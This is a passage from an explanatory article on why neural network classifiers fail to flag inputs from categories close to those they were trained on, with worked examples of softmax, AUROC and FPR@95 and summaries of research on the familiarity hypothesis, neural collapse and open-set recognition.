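# Why neural network classifiers fail on categories close to those they were trained on

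## What a classifier computes, and what lies outside its training data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording or a piece of text, and the categories may be breeds of dog, kinds of skin lesion, or "gun" and "no gun". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network by running labelled examples through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors.

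The training distribution is the population of inputs and labels that those examples come from. An input from that population is in-distribution, and any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). An ordinary classifier is also closed-set, meaning that it assigns every input to one of its training categories. If an input belongs to none of them, the classifier still returns one, often with a high probability. These errors are hardest to catch when the input resembles a training category, because the wrong answer also looks plausible.

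### From pixels to a category

A shop scale might use a camera and a neural network to tell apples, pears and lemons apart. The camera produces a grid of pixel values, which the network converts layer by layer into a shorter list of numbers. The numbers in the last hidden layer are called features. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and few correspond to a simple property such as roundness.

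Suppose this network has only two, with values 2 and 1 for the fruit now on the scale. For each category the network holds one weight per feature. It multiplies, adds up, and so obtains a raw score for the category, the logit. (Most networks also add a constant for each category, which is zero in this example.)

| Category | Weighted sum of features | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
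|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.93 |
| Pear | 0.5 × 2 + 0.0 × 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| Lemon | 0.0 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

The last two columns are the work of the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to one (apart from rounding). It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, here about 59:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

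where $o_j$ is the logit of category $j$. The network's answer is the category with the highest probability, so the display shows "apple".

Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves −6.0, −9.0 and −9.5. This divides each exponential and their total by the same factor, about 22,000, so the probabilities are still 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning calls this property shift invariance, meaning that only the differences between logits matter. An object that matches the apple weights strongly can therefore receive the same 0.93 as an object that matches nothing on the list well but matches apple best. The probabilities show which category fits best, but softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might help show whether any category fits well.

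An exercise in *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a shopper choosing between apples and oranges, then adds a third option, "neither", with a fixed score of zero. If the scale has the same option, "neither" gets a probability of about 0.02 with the original logits and more than 0.99 after the subtraction, so the overall level of the logits now affects the result. But the extra option helps little on its own, because the training data contain no examples of "neither" from which the network could learn when all three logits should be low. Engineers can collect some examples, but not all of them. As Bendale and Boult (2015) pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, an "other" category covers only the unknown objects that somebody thought of in advance.

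### Why training and testing miss the problem

Training reduces a number called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. If the fruit is an apple, the loss is −ln 0.926, or about 0.08. If it is a lemon, the loss is about 3.6. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities, adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the loss nor the correction that training applies to the logits. For an apple, the correction raises the apple logit in proportion to 0.074 and lowers the pear and lemon logits in proportion to 0.046 and 0.028, so the changes sum to zero.

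The loss also keeps falling after the answer is right. Doubling all three logits raises the probability of "apple" from 0.93 to 0.997 and cuts the loss from 0.08 to 0.003 without changing the decision. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) attributes overconfidence to the way training keeps increasing the logits, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart.

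Testing doesn't normally expose any of this. Engineers usually count how often the network correctly labels images held back from training, and all of those images belong to categories on its list. A scale that would call a nectarine an apple with probability 0.93 can score as well as one that would respond to the nectarine by giving each fruit on its list a probability of one third, because the test contains no nectarines. Such tests assume that all test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, calls the closed-world assumption.

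A network that separates cars from trucks needs only the features that distinguish cars from trucks. Features that would set a dog apart from both don't help with this task, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that one shouldn't expect the network to have learned them. If the dog shares some features with trucks, the network labels it a truck, perhaps with great confidence.

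### Changed inputs and new categories

Conditions of use can depart from the training distribution in two quite different ways. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for its category. Under covariate shift the inputs look different while the categories, and what counts as a member of each, stay the same:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

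*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Under semantic shift, inputs come from categories that were absent in training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system that has no category for bicycles and encounters one. The paper treats changes in conditions and changes in category as separate axes, so an input can differ from the training data along either or both. For example, a bicycle at night differs along both if the system was trained only on daytime images and has no category for bicycles.

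Formal definitions of semantic shift are less settled. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as a change in $p(y \mid x)$ while $p(x)$ stays roughly constant. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that a change in the categories also changes the inputs. This seems the better description when the category is new, because adding nectarines, for example, also adds pictures of nectarines. Some authors also use the term for a change in how common each label is. For a closed-set classifier, the case that matters is the narrow one, in which the input's true category is not on the list.

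New categories can lie at different distances from the old ones. For the shop scale, a nectarine would be near-OOD, since it resembles an apple, and a shoe would be far-OOD. Everybody agrees on the shoe, but studies draw the line between near and far in different places:

- Yang and colleagues count a dataset as near when it differs from the training data only in its categories, and as far when the style of the images is obviously different too. By this rule, small pictures of clothing are near to handwritten digits, because the backgrounds look alike.
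- Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to that benchmark, sort by image content for small datasets. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they found content too ambiguous and sorted by how hard existing detectors found each dataset.

Between the two versions, iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, moved from the near-OOD group to the far-OOD group for ImageNet. The second rule is also partly circular. If researchers put the difficult datasets in the near group, near-OOD data is harder on that benchmark by construction. The boundary between in-distribution and OOD data is not fixed either. Anthony and colleagues argue that nobody can define it absolutely in advance, because doing so would presuppose a perfect detector.

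### How a detector works, and how researchers grade it

A detector added to the classifier computes a score for how unusual an input looks and flags the input as OOD if the score is at or above a threshold. Otherwise, the classifier's answer stands. The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability, which the classifier already produces. For the fruit on the scale, this score is 0.07. Other scores use the largest raw logit, or the distance between the input's features and those of the training images.

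The simplest way to reject unknown inputs is to set a threshold on the classifier's probabilities. Bendale and Boult cautioned that this rejects *uncertain* predictions, so it catches unknown categories only when the classifier is uncertain about them, and their caution still applies. In their experiments the threshold helped somewhat, but only a small fraction of unknown inputs produced uncertain predictions. A threshold can also reject a familiar image that is hard to classify for ordinary reasons, such as two objects in one picture.

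Two measures are the most common in the literature, and a small example shows how they work. Suppose a detector scores 100 images from familiar categories and 100 from new ones, and each score is one of only three values.

| Score | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 10 |
| Medium | 25 | 30 |
| High | 5 | 60 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen new image scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. With 100 images of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs. The 60 new images with a high score rank above the 95 familiar ones with a low or medium score in 5,700 pairs. The 30 new images with a medium score rank above the 70 familiar ones with a low score in another 2,100. The 1,750 tied pairs count half, which adds 875. The total is 8,675 out of 10,000, an AUROC of about 0.87. Guessing gives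 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images (a 95% true positive rate). In this example, that threshold flags only the high scores. The detector then accepts 95 familiar images and the 40 new images with low or medium scores, so its FPR@95 is 40% despite a respectable AUROC. Anyone who relies on the detector in practice should probably care more about FPR@95 than AUROC.

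Some papers define FPR@95 the other way round. Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the new ones. Figures computed under the two definitions are not comparable.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and used the highest softmax probability as the score. The AUROC averaged 0.88 on near-OOD datasets and 0.91 on far-OOD ones, so the probabilities do carry some information about unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) documents talks and papers claiming that they carry none, which is too strong.

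Unfamiliar inputs aren't always harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Anthony and colleagues tested a skin lesion classifier on photographs with ink marks, which its training images lacked. One common feature-distance detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than on black ink, which is not. This is evidence against the assumption that similarity alone determines difficulty, although the finding doesn't carry over directly to new categories because the marks were on familiar kinds of image.

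### Coping with change and noticing novelty

People often confuse two things they want from a classifier, generalisation and detection. Generalisation means still giving the right answer when the inputs change but the categories do not, such as labelling a blurry photo of a dog as a dog. Detection means recognising when an input belongs to no known category, which the system should flag because none of the available labels is right. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known categories correctly while rejecting those from unknown ones.

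A detector that reacts to anything unusual will do badly on the blurry dog. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet by expanding the set of images a detector should accept. They added corrupted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs, all of the familiar categories. For most detectors, the AUROC on near-OOD data fell by more than 10 percentage points. With the highest softmax probability as the score, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The classifier's accuracy was also lower, at 54% on the expanded set against 76% on ordinary test images.

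Improving a network's ability to detect new categories can make it less accurate on altered images of the old ones. Outlier exposure trains a network to give all categories equal probabilities when it is shown unrelated images. When Li and colleagues applied it to a network for CIFAR-10, detection of new categories improved on most of their benchmarks, but accuracy on altered images of the old categories dropped by over 10%. They see a design conflict, because engineers build networks to keep their predictions the same when the camera or style changes, so a detector that relies on those predictions has little information about such changes.

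The two abilities can also improve together. In an evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, adding randomly altered copies of the training images (a method called AugMix) raised accuracy on the enlarged familiar set from 54% to 57% and the near-OOD AUROC from 0.61 to 0.63, though both gains were small. A report of good performance "out of distribution" may refer to either ability, so it is worth checking which one the researchers measured.

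The first cases are small laboratory networks and ImageNet models, followed by skin-lesion software, school gun detectors and wildlife classifiers. The later cases cover networks retrained on new classes, fine-tuned large models, image-text models trained on the web, and tests of extrapolation.

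## A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks is shown dogs

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small image network, on three of the ten CIFAR-10 categories: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly labelled about 95% of test images from those categories. When they showed it photographs of dogs and plotted the features, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A detector that measured distances between features distinguished dogs from images of the trained categories with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

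The detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, in units of the cloud's own spread. For each training category $c$, one computes the average features $\mu_c$. One also computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies within the categories and which features vary together. An image with features $z$ then gets the score

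$$s(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

which is the squared distance to the nearest category. A larger score means a more unusual image.

Suppose cats average 6 on one feature and 2 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and the two features vary independently. An image with values 7 and 3 is one unit above each average. That is one standard deviation on the first feature and two on the second, so its squared distance from the average cat is 1² + 2² = 5. A photograph of a dog with values 6 and 2 has a distance of zero, whatever the dog looks like.

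The network probably labelled most of the dogs as cats, because its last layer computes its scores from the features alone. Li and colleagues do not report the labels.

The overlap is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the plot shows only the two directions in which the features vary most. With three well-separated categories, those directions mainly show the gaps between aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so a small gap between cats and dogs could lie in a direction that the plot leaves out. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction, but it is only one way of scoring. A stricter check would be to train a simple classifier on the features of labelled cats and dogs and see whether it can separate them. Li and colleagues ran a check of this kind on ImageNet networks, which the next section covers. The claim that the three-category network's features contain nothing that distinguishes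 dogs is still an inference.

A network can fail even on a new category that people would not find visually similar to its training categories. Li and colleagues also tested their example of a network trained only on cars and trucks using LeNet-5, a much smaller and older design. Its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated them.

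### Why training left the dogs among the cats

As with the cars and trucks, training did not reward features that distinguish dogs from cats. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so also detecting muzzle length may not lower the loss any further. Since no training image shows a dog, two networks can have exactly the same loss even if only one of them treats dogs as cats.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, work out a version of this argument for a linear model with two categories. Write each input as $x = y\,a + s$. Here $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, $a$ is the direction in which the two categories differ, and $s$ is everything else in the image, which has no connection with the label. The model computes features $z = Ax$ and multiplies them by weights $w$, and training minimises

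$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert A\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for two categories. The second is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions at right angles to $a$ increases the penalty and provides no information about the label, so the best solution can drop it. If a new input differs from a familiar one only by a shift $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, then $A\delta = 0$ and the features do not change. If $a$ is the difference between cats and vehicles and $\delta$ is the difference between a cat and a dog, the dog gets the same features as the cat.

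Real networks are nonlinear, and their training stops before reaching a perfect solution. They also start from random or pretrained weights, which can leave some sensitivity to muzzles that training never removes. The argument therefore explains why one shouldn't count on a network having a feature for dogs, but it doesn't prove that every network lacks one.

### Familiar features that are missing

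Many detectors nevertheless do much better than guessing on new categories, and *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation. It builds on an earlier finding that the largest logit, one of the simplest scores, matches more elaborate methods. It proposes that this logit is lower for new objects mainly because the image lacks familiar features, not because the network has detected anything novel.

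Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 categories and tested it on all ten. Images from the six known categories averaged about 10 features with a value above 1, and images from the four new ones averaged about 6. A map of the features showed the known categories in six clusters away from the centre, with most of the new images in the middle. In the three-category experiment, the dogs lay among the cats instead. Both results fit the hypothesis, because a new object can have few or many of the features the network responds to.

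The shop scale from the previous section shows what this does to the probabilities.

| Object on the scale | Features | Logits (apple, pear, lemon) | Probability of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical apple | 2.0, 1.0 | 4.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Object with half as much of each feature | 1.0, 0.5 | 2.0, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Nectarine | 1.9, 0.9 | 3.75, 0.95, 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Nectarine with both features stronger than in an apple | 2.2, 1.1 | 4.4, 1.1, 0.55 | 0.95 |

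Halving the logits also halves the gaps between them, so the top probability falls from 0.93 to 0.72. A threshold of 0.8 would catch that object but miss both nectarines. The second nectarine gets a higher probability and a larger top logit than a typical apple. These detectors depend on a drop that does not occur when a new category shares most of the familiar features.

### Blurring the object

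The missing features might belong to the object or to its surroundings. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. They trained a network on eight categories, including dogs, trains and bicycles, and held out seven, including cats, buses and motorbikes. Because the collection is small, they added about 295,000 ImageNet photographs of matching objects. They then replaced the object in each test photograph with a heavily blurred copy and left the background alone. If a feature changes its value when only the object is blurred, it must depend at least partly on the object. (The outline stays visible, so features that respond only to shape may not change.)

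They called a feature a presence feature if blurring lowered its value and an absence feature if blurring raised it. Each feature also has a positive or negative weight for a given category, which makes four types. A feature's contribution to a category's logit is its weight times its value. For every photograph of a new object, they took the category with the largest logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its average contribution for known objects of that category. The table shows how far the contributions fell below these averages for the photograph whose largest logit was the lowest.

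| Type of feature | Effect on the category's logit | Amount by which it lowered the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Responds to the object and raises the logit | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Responds when the object is missing and lowers the logit | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | Responds to the object and lowers the logit | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | Responds when the object is missing and raises the logit | 0.050 |

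Positive presence features account for 83% of the total. This photograph is the most extreme case, but these features produced virtually all of the variation in the score across all 857 photographs of new objects. In the photographs that scored as least novel, they contributed more than they do for an average known object.

This is good evidence for the hypothesis as an explanation of why the largest logit falls, but weaker evidence for it as an account of the features the network has learned. The network could have a feature that responds to something only dogs have. If that feature's weights were close to zero for every known category, it would add almost nothing to any logit, and this analysis would not reveal it.

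### Two predictions about detectors

Dietterich and Guyer also derived predictions from the hypothesis and tested them. One was that the largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance. The logit weights each feature by its relevance to a particular category, while the Mahalanobis distance, as they used it, applies a single measure of spread to all categories. If the useful signal is the absence of features that matter for a category, the distance should dilute it with features that don't. They measured these AUROCs, averaged over five random choices of known and new categories:

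| Dataset | Known and new categories | Largest logit | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet categories) | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |

In these figures, the Mahalanobis distance scored close to chance even where the largest logit did well, so its AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs does not by itself show that they were undetectable. The overlap in the plot is separate and more important evidence.

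The prediction held in these tests, but the large gap does not appear everywhere. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports tests on held-out categories in eight datasets, including tissue slides and satellite images. With a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.72 and the highest softmax probability averaged 0.73. Which score does better evidently depends on the data and the training, so comparing them is a fairly weak test of the hypothesis.

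Another prediction was that hiding part of a familiar object should make it look new. With ordinary photographs from PASCAL, the largest logit separated known from new objects with an AUROC of 0.671. The AUROC fell to 0.540 when Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects and left the new ones sharp. This drop would be expected if the score depends on familiar features. But a detector that responded to novelty might also flag the blurred objects, because a heavily blurred patch in a sharp photograph is itself novel.

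They expect another failure when a photograph contains both a familiar and a new object. A cat beside a dog would supply all the usual cat features, so the largest logit would stay high and the dog would go undetected. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

### When each category shrinks to a point

If training continues long after a network has learned to classify its training images, the network tends towards a state that researchers call neural collapse. In the limit, all cats have the same features, all trucks have the same features, and the category averages lie as far apart as possible at equal angles. For three categories, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and the weights of the last layer line up with its corners.

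A ResNet-18 has 512 features, but after full collapse on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of its training images would differ in only two directions, both in the plane of the triangle. In general, $C$ categories need at most $C-1$ directions. This separates the training categories well but leaves little room for other distinctions. However, collapse on the training images does not by itself determine where the features of a dog image will lie.

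*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures how far this process goes when all the training images come from a single domain, meaning one visual setting such as microscope slides or satellite images. The measure is the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variation that lies in direction $i$. Variation spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5, and variation in one direction gives 1. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training categories in six of the eight datasets. A network trained on six kinds of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2.

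The two exceptions were photographs of rocks, at about 62 times the number of categories, and photographs of waste, at about 13 times. Images within a category vary widely in both, and Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that the network cannot discard this variation without losing cues it needs for classification.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), gives a theoretical reason to expect a loss of information. It treats training as a trade-off that minimises

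$$I(x;z) - \beta\,I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises features $z$ for retaining information about the image $x$, and the second rewards them for retaining information about the label $y$. If every training image is a tissue slide, the fact that it is a tissue slide doesn't help to predict the label. Under ideal compression, the features lose that fact completely. The paper's example is a network that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because purple never mattered in training.

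The same paper reports tests on 11 single-domain datasets. For each dataset, the researchers held out a third of the categories, trained on the rest, and tested on the held-out categories and images from other domains. They repeated this with five random selections of categories. Both papers use the reversed definition of FPR@95, which counts familiar images wrongly flagged.

Some results don't fit the usual pattern, in which categories near the training data are harder to detect than distant ones. For a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images, the highest softmax probability had an FPR@95 of 41% on held-out types of land and 50% on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. For the colon tissue network, the average over eight outside datasets was 53%, ranging from 3% for chest X-rays to 96% for photographs of textures.

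However, the features still held some information about the domain. On the same colon network, the Mahalanobis distance reduced the outside average from 53% to 12.5%, which would be impossible if the features held none. The theorem describes an ideal limit, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments do not measure the lost information directly.

New categories from the same domain were hard for every method. In the 2026 tests, eight scores applied to an ordinary ResNet-50 had average FPR@95 values of 70% to 76% on held-out categories, compared with 26% to 55% on images from other domains. Yang, Kar and colleagues call detecting held-out categories "largely unsolved".

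A network can fail on new categories without having collapsed. The rock network kept a rich set of directions, yet in the 2025 tests the highest softmax probability had an FPR@95 of 86% on held-out rocks and 72% on images from other domains, both worse than for colon tissue. The rock dataset has only about 1,500 training images, which may explain part of the difference.

An intervention gives better evidence that the arrangement of features matters. *Beyond the Class Subspace* gave the network a second task during training, which was to predict features from DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels on varied images. The directions that separate the training categories were first removed from those features. The effective rank of the colon network rose from 5.2 to 12.1. Averaged over the eight datasets, the Mahalanobis distance's FPR@95 on held-out categories fell from 70% to 59%. Even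 at 59%, catching nearly all the new images means rejecting more than half of the familiar ones.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tried the opposite and added CenterLoss to a network trained on CIFAR-10. With this penalty, which pulls the features of each category closer together, the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is small, and the test sets were house numbers, pure noise and categories chosen because they have no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10. Ray had also calibrated the detector on other house-number images from the same collection. The result agrees with the work on single domains but provides little evidence about dogs and cats.

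### The label of the nearest training image

A closed-set classifier has to label the dog as an aeroplane, a cat or a truck. A natural guess is that it chooses the label of the most similar training image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* by leaving one category out of training, showing the network images from that category, and counting how often its answer matched the label of the nearest training image.

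The researchers measured nearness in two ways. The first was to compare images pixel by pixel. The second was to pass all images through a separate network, also trained without the held-out category, and use its last-layer features both to measure distance and as the input to the classifier. The table shows the average rate of agreement and the rate expected from random answers.

| Training data | Random answers | Pixels, ordinary training | Pixels, robust training | Features, ordinary training | Features, robust training |
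|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 11% | 49% | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 24% | 34% | 82% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad categories) | 5% | 18% | 29% | 66% | 72% |
| ImageNet (100 categories) | 1% | 4% | 4% | 12% | 16% |

The answers are far from random, but for colour photographs they usually differ from the label of the image nearest in pixels. Two photographs can be close in pixels just because both have a blue background. The answers match the nearest image's label much more often when distance is measured in features, probably because the first network has already clustered the images by category. An unseen object that lands in a cluster then gets that cluster's label from both the classifier and its nearest neighbour.

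Agreement also varies with the category. For one set of ordinary networks trained on digits, it was 76% when the researchers held out the fours and 27% when they held out the ones. They suggest that fours may look like nines. If so, a network could score well by calling every four a nine, regardless of which training image was nearest. In that case, a high average rate is only loose evidence that networks behave like nearest-neighbour classifiers.

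The columns for robust training refer to a method that protects networks against adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has altered slightly in order to change the network's answer. The version in the table, called TRADES, adds a term to the loss:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i) + \beta \max_{\lVert x' - x_i\rVert \le r} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x'),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

For each training image $x_i$, it searches within a distance $r$ for the altered image $x'$ whose predicted probabilities differ most from the original's, and penalises the difference. The difference is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This makes the network make similar predictions for all images within a small distance of each training image.

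Images from the unseen category are much too far away to fall inside those balls. For 186 of 190 networks, fewer than 2% of the unseen images were closer to their nearest training image than the closest adversarial example the researchers could find. Robust training evidently changes the network's answers well beyond the region where it applies the penalty. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues hypothesize that this results from how neural networks extend what they have learned.

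Robust training changes which familiar label the network gives to an image from a new category, but does not help it detect that the category is new. It also greatly reduces accuracy on the familiar categories. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with aeroplanes held out, agreement between the network's label and that of the nearest image in pixels rose from 36% to 52%, while accuracy on the nine remaining categories dropped from 90% to 66%.

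Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also prove that naming the nearest category can take far fewer examples than recognising that an input is new. Suppose every category has a common form and a rare form, such as ordinary cats and hairless cats. A detector needs examples of the rare cats to decide that a strange animal is not just a rare kind of cat, but ordinary cats are enough for deciding that the animal is closer to cats than to trucks. In their construction, with $C$ categories and rare forms making up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, detection needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon$ examples, while naming the nearest category needs at most on the order of $C \log C$. With 10 categories and a share of one in a thousand, that is 10,000 examples against about 23, ignoring constant factors. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not establish that photographs of animals are among them.

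### What more categories would change

If training keeps only the features that its categories require, then training on more categories should keep more features. Dietterich and Guyer tested this remaining prediction by picking 10 known and 10 new categories from CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the 10 known categories and another on those 10 plus the 80 left over. They scored each image by the largest of the 10 original logits, ignoring the 80 extra ones. Training on the extra categories raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

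The features had also changed. The researchers counted a feature as active on an image if its value was in the top 40% of all values for that network. In the network with 10 categories, most features were active on 30% to 50% of the known images, and none on fewer than 20%. With 90 categories, many features were active less often, and five were active on at most 2% of the images. These look more specialised, and might respond to a cat's face, for example, rather than to fur in general. But 20 features became active on at least 70% of the images, and Dietterich and Guyer do not know what the network uses them for.

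The experiment does not isolate the effect of the extra categories. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per category, so the second network also saw nine times as many images. Because CIFAR-100 consists of groups of related categories, the 80 extra ones will also often have included close relatives of the 10 new ones. Learning to tell wolves from foxes prepares a network for dogs better than learning to tell clocks from lamps.

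Better features also need a score that uses them. On the network with 90 categories, the largest logit reached 0.886 but the Mahalanobis distance only 0.588. With DINOv2's original features, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR@95 in the single-domain tests of 1% for images from other domains but 81% for held-out categories from the same domain, worse than the 70% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Training on varied images had produced features that separate satellite images from X-rays, but the distance gave no special weight to the features that separate a forest from a river.

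Dietterich and Guyer compare these networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper. Kittens raised seeing only vertical stripes later ignored a rod held horizontally, and those raised with horizontal stripes ignored a vertical one. The comparison suggests that the kind of variety in training matters as well as the amount. One could test this by adding a fourth category to the original network's training, ships in one version and foxes in another, and then showing both versions dogs. If the explanation based on training rewards is right, the foxes should help much more, because only in that version does training penalise the network for treating every furry animal as a cat.

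## ImageNet classifiers asked to reject categories they were never taught

At the usual threshold, most ImageNet networks accept more than half of the images from new categories, even though their training should make them better at detecting new kinds of object. They are trained to distinguish 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so they should have learned far more features than a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers disagree about whether more accurate classifiers will gradually solve this problem or whether classifiers are unsuited to the task.

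### Four ways to score an image

Most detectors for ImageNet networks leave the trained network alone and compute a score from its outputs. Writing $o_k$ for the logit of category $k$, three simple scores are

$$s_{\text{prob}} = 1-\max_k \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}},\qquad s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k o_k,\qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log\sum_k e^{o_k}$$

They use the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy. A higher value always means a more unusual image. The energy combines the logits of all categories, although the largest logit usually dominates the sum.

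The table applies them to invented logits for three ImageNet categories and ignores the other 997.

| Image | Logits (husky, malamute, teapot) | One minus top probability | Minus largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a teapot | 0, 0, 8 | 0.001 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Husky that could pass for a malamute | 8, 8, 0 | 0.50 | −8.0 | −8.7 |
| New object with few familiar features | 1, 1, 4 | 0.09 | −4.0 | −4.1 |
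| New breed of dog that resembles a husky | 8, 4, 0 | 0.02 | −8.0 | −8.0 |

Probability ranks the husky as the most unusual image, even though it belongs to a familiar category, because the classifier splits its probability between two breeds. The maximum logit and the energy rank the new object as the most unusual, and none of the three scores flags the new breed.

Ambiguous images like the husky are common when a network has many similar categories. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) reports that researchers proposed the maximum logit for this reason. In early experiments, it beat the maximum softmax probability by over 10% in AUROC on some large datasets but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

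OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2015, was the first open-set method for deep networks. For each category, it averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a curve to the largest distances from that average, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For a new image, the curve gives a number $q_k$ between 0 and 1, which is high if the image lies unusually far from the average for category $k$. OpenMax moves that share of the logit to an extra "unknown" category:

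$$\hat o_k = (1-q_k)\,o_k, \qquad \hat o_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k q_k\,o_k$$

It does this only for the few highest-scoring categories, and reduces $q_k$ for those lower in the ranking. Softmax then turns the revised logits into probabilities, and the system rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable category or if the top probability is too low.

Suppose $q$ is 0.9 for the new object in the table, and OpenMax revises only the teapot logit. That logit falls from 4 to 0.4, "unknown" gets a logit of 3.6, and the probability of "unknown" is 0.84. If the new breed's logits are close to the husky average, its $q$ might be 0.1. The husky logit then falls only to 7.2, and "husky" is still the top prediction, with a probability of 0.96. OpenMax uses more of the logits than the simpler scores do, but it also depends on the new category producing unusual logits.

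### Closer categories are harder to reject

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, used the tree of life to measure the effect of closeness. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, all from the iNaturalist 2021 collection. They trained from scratch because a pretrained model might already have seen the new species. They then sorted the remaining species by the number of steps up the tree to a common ancestor with a training species. One step means that the new species shares a genus with a training species. For the bird networks, four steps means a bird from a new order, and seven means a plant or a fungus.

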